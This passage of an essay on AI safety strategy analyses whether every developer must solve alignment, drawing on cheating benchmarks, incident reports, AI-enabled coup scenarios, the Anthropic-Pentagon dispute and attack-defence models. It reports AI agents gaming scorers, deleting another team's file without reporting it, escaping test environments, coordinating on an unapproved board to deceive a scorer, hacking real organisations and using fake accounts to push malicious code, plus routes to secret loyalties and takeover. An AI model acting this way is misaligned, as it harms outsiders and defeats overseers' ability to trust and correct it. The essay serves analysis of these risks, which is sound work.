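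Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they cheat in this way while doing ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design. There are 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting this. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results that Gray Swan and Faisal give:

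| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate might be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol. But sampling error of that size can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

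OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Yet Google's best model differs more from Google's worst than from OpenAI's best, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. So counting developers may be a mistake. A company that knows how to train a well-behaved model may still sell others that it trained earlier, more cheaply or for another purpose, and any of them could be the weak link. The ranking also changes with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

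The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not reliably cheat more or less often, which AISI takes to mean that the details of training matter a great deal. If that is right, developers can reduce cheating, but they can't count on it disappearing as their systems become more capable. Carlsmith thought the number of developers would matter in that situation.

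Cheating is only limited evidence about takeover. Reward hacking shows that developers have trained a model to get a good score without fully getting it to do what they wanted, and a dangerous misalignment might begin the same way. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But a model that deletes a file to finish a chore isn't necessarily seeking power. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. When AISI asked models about their actions, the models often described them as permitted, and some may really have misunderstood the rules.

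*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives a better idea of how far cheating is from takeover. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overstepped its limits and showed some deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. Some incidents came close to the severity required for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their developer's control. METR judged that a deployment able to survive a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' demonstrated abilities.

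A low score is weak evidence that a system is aligned, since a misaligned system might behave well in a test and misbehave later. Gray Swan's benchmark can therefore identify some careless developers, but it can't show that the others have solved alignment.

The failures may also spread from one system to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, which could see their teammates' submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, including agents that rarely did so alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of teammates' submissions, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. If this also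 happens when agents from different developers work together, a careless developer's model might make a careful developer's model behave worse, and the careful developer's success would then depend on the careless developer's.

### Whether a leader can show that it has succeeded

In several tests during 2026, models went beyond cheating and attacked real outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They were also running without the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were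 real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Other leading developers had similar trouble. In July, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. None of these incidents came near a takeover, and they happened while developers were testing the models' ability to hack. But good results on other tests do not rule out such behaviour, since OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests a few months later.

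The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as severe. A developer can therefore take seven months to notice that its model broke into somebody's computers, even when the model did nothing to hide it.

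In a separate incident, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately let it access the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models could tell they were being tested. If the models could tell, their better behaviour means that Anthropic's tests are getting worse at detecting failure, rather than that Anthropic is getting better at alignment.

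Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the danger from the company's models was low as of July. Its reasons are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across many situations, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment remained. The report concedes that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

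Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement is a poor guide to future risk because Anthropic and its rivals are all working to make models more capable. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it removed nothing.

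Outsiders have since gained a better view, but they can't always publish what they see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A leader that worries about less careful rivals has good reason to keep such information secret, but governments and competitors then have to take much of the evidence on trust.

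If every developer must solve alignment, somebody has to examine every developer as closely as METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed the risk from AI agents inside those companies. xAI, whose model Grok cheated in half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests, did not take part.

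## Who must be constrained to prevent a power grab

Examining every developer that closely would still not prevent every power grab, because a president could attempt one with AI that somebody else built. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry most about executives of frontier projects, heads of state and military officials. They don't estimate how many of these people would want to seize power, but they think the person most likely to do so starts out wanting only somewhat more of it, perhaps for its own sake, to advance an ideology, or because holding back seems likely to end in catastrophe. Even someone who set out to protect the world from careless developers could come to reason that way.

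### The people in a position to try

Mature democracies rarely have military coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-enabled coups* describes three risk factors that could weaken this protection: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

AI systems have a singular loyalty if they openly answer to one leader. A head of state is well placed to arrange this because he can present it as ordinary obedience to the commander-in-chief. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he couldn't be confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, forbids an army of robots loyal to the president, though he thought such an army would go against the Constitution's intent. In a war or another emergency, a leader could put these systems into service with much less scrutiny.

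A secret loyalty is a disposition, deliberately hidden in an AI system, to serve one person or group. Government officials, senior employees and foreign spies might all try to create one, but Davidson and his co-authors think an executive of a leading project is the most likely to do so. Creating one today would take a lot of technical work by people who might object or tell others. If AI systems took over the research, the executive might not need human help.

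Exclusive access means a few people have far stronger AI capabilities than everyone else. Executives get it by default if their company is far enough ahead, while a head of state would have to demand it, most likely in the name of national security. Outsiders might not know about it. When *AI-enabled coups* came out in April 2025, companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do.

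| Risk factor | Who is best placed | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Heads of state and military commanders | Courts, legislators and officials can see it happening and object |
| Secret loyalty | Executives of a leading project | Auditors or colleagues may find it, even years later |
| Exclusive access | Executives, and officials who can demand it | Others may have equally strong AI, or insist on a share |

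A president and a chief executive therefore face different obstacles. The president acts openly and claims a legitimate reason for each step, so he has no secret to expose, but his opponents can fight him at every stage. The executive has to keep a secret for years, and Davidson told AXRP that somebody might find an old copy of a model five years later and run a better test on it. He also expects armies to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose model, with military reviewers looking for signs of tampering. These obstacles may make a company coup technically impossible.

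Filan suggested that fear of misalignment might also deter a power grab. An executive who has given an AI a secret loyalty knows the AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether it is also hiding goals of its own. Even a 5% chance of this might put off someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson wasn't convinced, because a company that deploys a system widely has presumably already accepted that risk. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to get their AI into the military faster than their competitors, and that fear of misalignment would discourage this.

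### Why one unconstrained person may be enough

In the past, usurpers needed a country's cooperation even after they had won. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one. A ruler with loyal AI would not need that cooperation, and could eventually replace his own allies. *AI-enabled coups* warns that his AI systems could keep him in power indefinitely and go on pursuing his goals far into the future. If so, nobody would get a second chance, and prevention would have to succeed every time, against everyone able to attempt a power grab.

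A power grab might also need little support. Davidson said on AXRP that 10% of AI systems could be enough if the other 90% responded to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing. He was replying to Filan, who supposed that a power grab would be hard to organise if AI systems were as varied in their loyalties as people are. Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. A minority can therefore prevail if the majority doesn't know that it is the majority.

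Defenders are worse off here than in the argument for keeping pace, where everyone else's AI systems compete against the misaligned ones. In Davidson's example, 90% of the systems have no improper loyalty but still don't help. Developers might well build military AI to stand aside when the legality of an order is in dispute, since that looks like the cautious choice. If every law-abiding system does this, the few disloyal ones face no resistance.

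A system that intervenes in constitutional crises is also dangerous, because it must decide who is in the right, and people would have to trust it to use weapons on that judgement. Davidson and Filan discussed the case of a US state that tries to secede, illegally but with broad public support. An automated army would have to support one side or stay out of it, and its designers would already have determined which, perhaps without realising it. Strict obedience to the law might prevent coups, but it might also prevent changes that most people would later be glad of, such as the illegal secession with which the United States began.

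The one unconstrained person need not be a leader. Within a company, the chief executive could try to create a secret loyalty in a model, but so could the staff who shape its character in the last stages of training. Davidson thought the most dangerous group would include both those staff and the people who test for hidden goals. In government, the officials who buy military software may matter more than the generals who use it. Even if there were only one frontier project and one powerful state, many people could enable a power grab if left unconstrained.

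Davidson compares the risk of a power grab with the risk that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. Keeping dangerous systems away from the very few people who want to kill everyone may be enough to prevent such an attack. But very many people want more power, and some of them will control powerful AI because of the jobs they hold. The authorities can't screen them out as they might screen out a terrorist, because nothing distinguishes them in advance from other successful politicians and executives.

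Progress on alignment could make a power grab more likely. If everybody knew that alignment was unsolved, a president would be foolish to entrust a coup to an army of robots. Davidson accepted that publicly solving alignment would remove this deterrent. He doubted that this made much difference overall, because he thought the more likely danger was an AI that seemed aligned but wasn't. A president might trust such an AI enough to use it in a coup, and the AI might then take power for itself.

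In 2024 the alignment researcher Seth Herd warned that self-improving AI may spread until disaster strikes if nobody dares to stop it. He expects the first AIs with human-level general intelligence to follow orders, partly because the people in charge of them like power and partly because obedience seems easier to train than good values. Sooner or later, he predicts, someone will order their AI to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the number of players keeps growing and whoever attacks first probably wins.

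The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking whatever the others do, may be too pessimistic a model here. A ruler might prefer his share of a very rich world to a gamble on ruling all of it, provided he trusts the others not to attack. The game would then resemble the weakest-link game that Brooks reproduces, which is stable both when everyone contributes and when no one does. Even then, one player ambitious or frightened enough to attack would end the peace. If each had a 1% chance of attacking each year, four players would have a 45% chance of getting through twenty years in peace, and nine would have a 16% chance.

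Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their standoff has held so far. Herd thought humanity might likewise survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a handful of governments controlled self-improving AI. An optimist could reply that more players make deterrence stronger, since an aggressor has to face all the others, but this is true only if the others can still fight back after the first strike.

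Herd's premises are also in tension. If a first strike can defeat every rival, the first careful group to have such an AI could have struck and ended the danger. If that group is too weak to stop the others, it is less clear why a later attacker would succeed. Both premises can hold if a first strike is practical but so bloody that careful people put it off, leaving it to someone ruthless, and Herd's argument depends on this being the case.

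### Why most ambitious people are not a threat

An obedient AI is much less useful to a would-be ruler if opponents have one just as good. *AI-enabled coups* acknowledges that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would struggle to take over a country, because people could keep each other in check. Nearly all of the thousand potential usurpers in the earlier calculation would therefore have no realistic chance without better AI than everyone else. The danger would come from the few with exclusive access, and would be greatest if a single project were far ahead.

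Dividing control also means that more people must be willing to take part before a power grab can succeed. Suppose that each of five officials independently has a 5% chance of being willing. If any of them could carry it out alone, there is a 23% chance that at least one is willing. If it took three of them, the chance that enough are willing would be about 0.1%. Real officials wouldn't decide independently, since a ringleader can persuade or threaten the others, but the gap is so large that dividing control would probably still help a great deal.

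Prevention then becomes a threshold problem, and not every official has to be trustworthy. But this works only if the unwilling officials resist. If four of the five would stand aside while the fifth acted, one willing official would be enough, and the chance would be 23% again.

*AI-enabled coups* does not recommend giving everyone every capability. Some capabilities are dangerous in the hands of terrorists or hostile states, so Davidson and his co-authors want different groups to share them:

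- Several government bodies should oversee military research.
- The people who secure critical systems should get the strongest hacking capabilities before anyone else.
- Employees and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty that the rest are unable to detect.
- Most of the public should be able to use AI that is good at planning and strategy.

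They consider it worst for only one actor to have a dangerous capability. Denying it to everyone is safer only if the safeguards hold against everybody, including the chief executive, because a single person who gets around them has exclusive access.

AI systems that are loyal to one person are dangerous even if everyone has equal access to AI. Davidson told AXRP that a president could probably stage a coup with AI no better than his opponents', as long as the army's AI systems obeyed him. He wouldn't need brilliant advice, because the strategy would be obvious. His opponents could ask their own AI what to do, but they couldn't install it in robots that the government controls, and it would have no legal authority to replace an automated government office. Preventing a power grab therefore requires stopping any one person from controlling too many weapons and offices, as well as from having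 the best AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect many potential usurpers to be opportunists, who would act if they had an easy chance but wouldn't work for years to create one. Safeguards that a determined person could remove would stop most of these people. That makes the weakest-link condition easier to meet than you would expect from the number of powerful people. Such safeguards don't help against the few who are determined, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

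### Seizing one country and seizing the world

Preventing power grabs could mean that nobody seizes any country, or only that nobody seizes the whole world. The first aim may be unachievable. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of a power grab by their own leaders, who have already completed half or more of the steps. He told AXRP that in China, a power grab might look more like cementing the existing system than like a coup.

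He said he sometimes felt a bit hopeless about preventing this. Democracies could refuse to sell powerful AI to autocracies, but he expected that only to delay the problem, since China would eventually develop its own and sell it to others. People who still hold some power in these countries might see the danger early and outmanoeuvre their ruler, who starts in a very strong position. If every country counts, failure is most likely in states that outsiders can barely influence.

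A power grab in a small country would be terrible for its people but wouldn't threaten everyone else. *AI-enabled coups* focuses more on the country that leads in AI. That was the United States in 2025, though the paper says it might later be China. If rapid AI progress gave the leading country overwhelming dominance, whoever seized power there might effectively control the rest of the world.

A little algebra separates the two aims. Let sᵢ be the chance that somebody seizes country i, and dᵢ the chance that this person could then go on to dominate the world. The chance that nobody seizes any country follows from the earlier formula for independent risks, with sᵢ in place of pᵢ. The chance that nobody seizes the world is

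(1 − s₁d₁)(1 − s₂d₂) … (1 − sₙdₙ).

If twenty countries each have an independent 5% risk of a seizure of power, the chance that all twenty avoid one is only 36%. But if only two of them are powerful enough to threaten the world, and a usurper in either would have a 50% chance of dominating it, the chance of avoiding a global seizure is 95%. If a usurper in any of the twenty had that 50% chance, the chance of avoiding a global seizure would be 60%.

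Much of the disagreement about power grabs can be described in terms of d. If only the leading country has a high d, protecting that country is enough to prevent a global seizure. Herd in effect assigns a high d to anyone who controls a self-improving AI, in any country, which would give the global problem a weakest-link condition too.

Preventing a power grab may require constraining only the leading state (the leading-actor condition), but it would still require constraining everyone inside that state who could seize control of it (the weakest-link condition).

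Davidson thinks protecting the leading country from a power grab would also make it less likely to dominate others by ordinary means. Many groups in the United States have some power, including people committed to trade and to the country's allies. Its AI companies compete for foreign customers, which keeps prices down. A dictator could order those companies to charge foreigners as much as possible and ignore everyone's interests but his own. Foreigners therefore have a direct stake in American checks and balances, although they have little say over them.

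Smaller countries still need some protection, because even if no one seized power globally, millions of people could live under rulers they had no hope of removing. According to *AI-enabled coups*, outside powers could stop a dictator from making his control of a single state permanent, unless they had signed lasting treaties not to interfere. Davidson adds that such a dictator might keep his country by striking a deal with a stronger one.

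Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, though he called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that they or the government would gain great power over it, and that executives would use it to increase their influence somewhat. He was less sure that anybody would then do something egregious, or that it would work. Giving those last two steps a 40% chance each yields 16%. The earlier steps aren't certain either, and three of them at 85% each would lower the total to about 10%.

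While explaining this, Davidson began to think the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a combined risk of 19%. The estimate is too rough for fine comparisons, but it shows that the total risk depends heavily on how many separate groups could attempt a coup.

He gave roughly the same probability for an AI takeover. That doesn't show that the two are equally hard to prevent, since his figures presumably already account for the prevention he expects. He ranked AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in importance, but thought an additional person could do more good by working on coups, because so few people were doing so.

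### Whether constraining developers constrains the state

If governments get their AI from companies, a few careful companies could perhaps constrain governments too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had some hope of this. They recommended that developers' contracts rule out dangerous uses, and argued in *AI-enabled coups* that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself.

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) tested this. It concerned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, both of which would be very useful to a would-be dictator, though the dispute wasn't about a power grab.

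The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for purposes such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited those two uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this prohibition and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

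On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts as a possible source of spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

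Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth made the formal designation in early March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are just as opaque, and its remaining reason for acting against Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

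Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He said the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had stayed within his authority. The two judges in the majority had emphasised at the hearing in May that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered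 the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. *AI-enabled coups* had warned that leaders would face less scrutiny in a crisis.

The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

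Anthropic could win in court and still fail to constrain the Pentagon. Even the California court said that the department was free to choose another vendor, so it had no need to change Anthropic's terms of service. A developer's restriction binds a government only if every capable supplier insists on something similar, which makes this a weakest-link problem. If each of five suppliers independently had a 0.8 probability of holding out, all five would hold out only about a third of the time. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that even a united refusal might not be enough.

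Technical enforcement would have made Anthropic's terms harder to break. *AI-enabled coups* treats terms that a developer enforces technically as more reliable than written promises, and if the model itself refuses certain tasks, the restriction doesn't depend on the customer's good faith. But the Pentagon could still have switched to a model that doesn't refuse those tasks.

A developer with a large lead would have more leverage, because its customer would lose something by leaving. Hegseth spoke of Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the government kept discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, even while it defended the ban in court. But a company that could deny an army the best AI would itself have an alarming amount of power. Project executives are among the people Davidson and his co-authors fear most, and executives who have good intentions in one case may not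 have them in the next. Amodei accepted in his public statement that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions.

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that contracts give both the company and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects, with legislators and courts overseeing them. Legislators could also ban military AI controlled by one person. A contract for "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and a statutory ban, unlike a single supplier's terms, would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon. Somebody would still have to enforce the ban against a president who claimed that national security required an exception, and the two courts that heard Anthropic's case differed over how far to defer to such claims.

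## How large a lead is needed to defend against everyone else

An aligned AI can protect people from later, misaligned ones only if it has time to prepare. Someone trying to seize power with the best AI has to act before anyone else can resist. Both outcomes depend on how far ahead the leader is and how long attack and defence take. People who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about these durations, and therefore about whether it is enough for the leader to succeed.

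### A model of lag, attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether a single superintelligent AI will end up controlling the future or several will share it. In their model, a leader and a follower each go through a period of growth called takeoff. By the end of it, an AI is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. A successful attack permanently disempowers its target. The model uses four lengths of time:

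- Takeoff time (TT) is how long the growth lasts, and is the same for both AIs.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the follower starts.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

The leader can strike TT + AT after it starts growing. On the same clock, the follower's defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, so the leader prevails alone if

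AT < LT + DT.

A follower that can defend exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it started later.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normally distributed random variable. The leader prevails if LT + DT − AT is greater than zero. If the three durations are independent, the mean of this quantity follows by adding and subtracting their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two cases. Here they are with the intermediate step filled in, taking the unit to be days:

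| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | LT + DT − AT | Chance that the leader prevails alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 | Nearly 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 | |
| Mean | 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 | About 0.003 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 | |

The leader would have to be 17 standard deviations unlucky to lose with the 60-day lag, and about 2.75 standard deviations lucky to win with the 15-day lag and the slower attack. These results are extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. If the 15-day lag had a standard deviation of 15 days instead of 3, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 0.003 to about 0.22. Real uncertainty about AI is probably at least that large.

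The model applies to AIs that seek power and improve themselves when they can. It also makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always succeeds against a target that has not completed its defence, and always fails otherwise.
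6. There is only one round.
7. Neither AI knows what the other has decided.
8. They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then relax the first four assumptions. An AI that weighs its chances may not attack even if it would probably win. Suppose it values victory at 100, a failed attack at 0 and peace at 50. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If it values peace at 90, that chance must be above 90%. They expect most power-seeking AIs to value victory far more than peace, and so to attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty.

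Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because an AI that prepares one while it is behind may be destroyed first. One proposal is therefore to keep AIs unsure of their rivals' capabilities. But this conflicts with a safeguard against power grabs, which is to let outsiders know what a company's internal models can do. *AI-enabled coups* warns that an executive with exclusive access to those models is more dangerous if outsiders lack this knowledge.

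### What a long lead does for a careful leader and for a ruthless one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein did not write about people who use obedient AI to seize power, but their inequalities can be extended to that case. If the leader's AI obeys a usurper, he can overpower the follower when

LT > AT − DT.

If the AI obeys a careful developer that only defends, the follower becomes the possible attacker. Its attack succeeds if LT + AT < DT, so the careful developer is safe when

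LT > DT − AT.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. The careful developer then needs no lead, while the usurper needs a lead of more than 27 days. If the attack takes 3 days and the defence takes 30, these requirements are reversed.

| | Lead of 10 days | Lead of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attack takes 30 days, defence takes 3 | Nobody's attack succeeds | Only the leader's attack succeeds |
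| Attack takes 3 days, defence takes 30 | Either side's attack can succeed | Only the leader's attack succeeds |

A long lead therefore protects people from misaligned latecomers if the leader is careful, but removes their protection against the leader if it isn't. With a 60-day lead, the outcome depends on the leader's AI and on whoever controls it. With a 10-day lead and slow defence, every actor has to be careful, which is the weakest-link condition. If defence is fast, a short lead is safest, because nobody can overpower the others.

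This suggests that a longer lead helps with alignment only where defence is slower than attack, and never makes a power grab by the leader harder. It also suggests that speeding up defence is better than extending the lead, because with faster defence a careful developer needs a smaller lead and a usurper needs a larger one.

The symmetry is imperfect. In the model, a careful leader has to defend only itself. A developer that wants to protect the world must also defend hospitals, power grids and foreign governments, which takes longer and so requires a longer lead than the table shows. A usurper may have an easier task than this developer, because he can leave most of the world alone until he controls his own country.

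Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that the model fits a conflict between AI and humans. Humans have no takeoff time or lag, and overpowering them might look more like an ordinary war than a race between two computer systems. The same objection applies to a coup against soldiers and officials. A president whose robot army is already loyal needs no technical lead, as Davidson pointed out, so the inequality is of little use in his case. The model fits best when the usurper's main advantage is better AI and his opponents could resist if they had time to catch up.

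### How the advantage changes as both sides spend more

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a defence is fairly likely to take longer than an attack, partly because cybersecurity research suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little. But in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show how this advantage can reverse, using a model in which an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws.

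Let the software contain N flaws. The attacker looks hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D, each finding a random selection. The defender repairs what it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
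|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more effort by both helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, more effort by both helps the defender, who is running out of flaws to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps where an invader can concentrate its forces, but a large enough army can hold the entire border. They think France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was one reason the Maginot Line of fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border.

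But a trend that favours defence doesn't make the defender safe. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds 90% of them, the attacker will still have about 90 that the defender doesn't know about. If one flaw would be enough for a takeover, the defender has to find almost all of them.

The pattern also requires the defender to be able to cover every point of attack, which is not always possible. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% hit their targets, one missile gets through out of 10, and 100 get through out of 1,000. More spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker, unless the ship can fill the air so completely that nothing gets past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think a defensive swarm of drones has a better chance, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on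 several attackers in turn.

AI that finds software flaws has much the same effect as attackers and defenders both spending more. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected it to help attackers at first and defenders in the long run, as long as defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders may also benefit sooner if everyone uses similar tools, because both sides will then tend to find the same flaws.

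*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more defensive spending always helps. It compares how much the next unit of AI investment would do for each side:

R = (effect of more attacking AI) / (effect of more defensive AI).

The defender has the advantage when R is less than 1. But attackers can also use AI to undermine AI defences, and they have more targets as the defender installs more of them. A security agent with access to every computer in a company, for example, would be well worth hijacking. R therefore rises as the defender invests more, and an early advantage can disappear.

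A lead lets the defender search for flaws before anyone else has a comparable tool. If the defender has found 900 of 1,000 flaws by the time a weaker attacker finds 100, the attacker can expect only 10 of those to be ones the defender missed. In 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders such a lead.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model called Claude Mythos Preview that could find and exploit serious software flaws. It didn't release the model to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Instead, it gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

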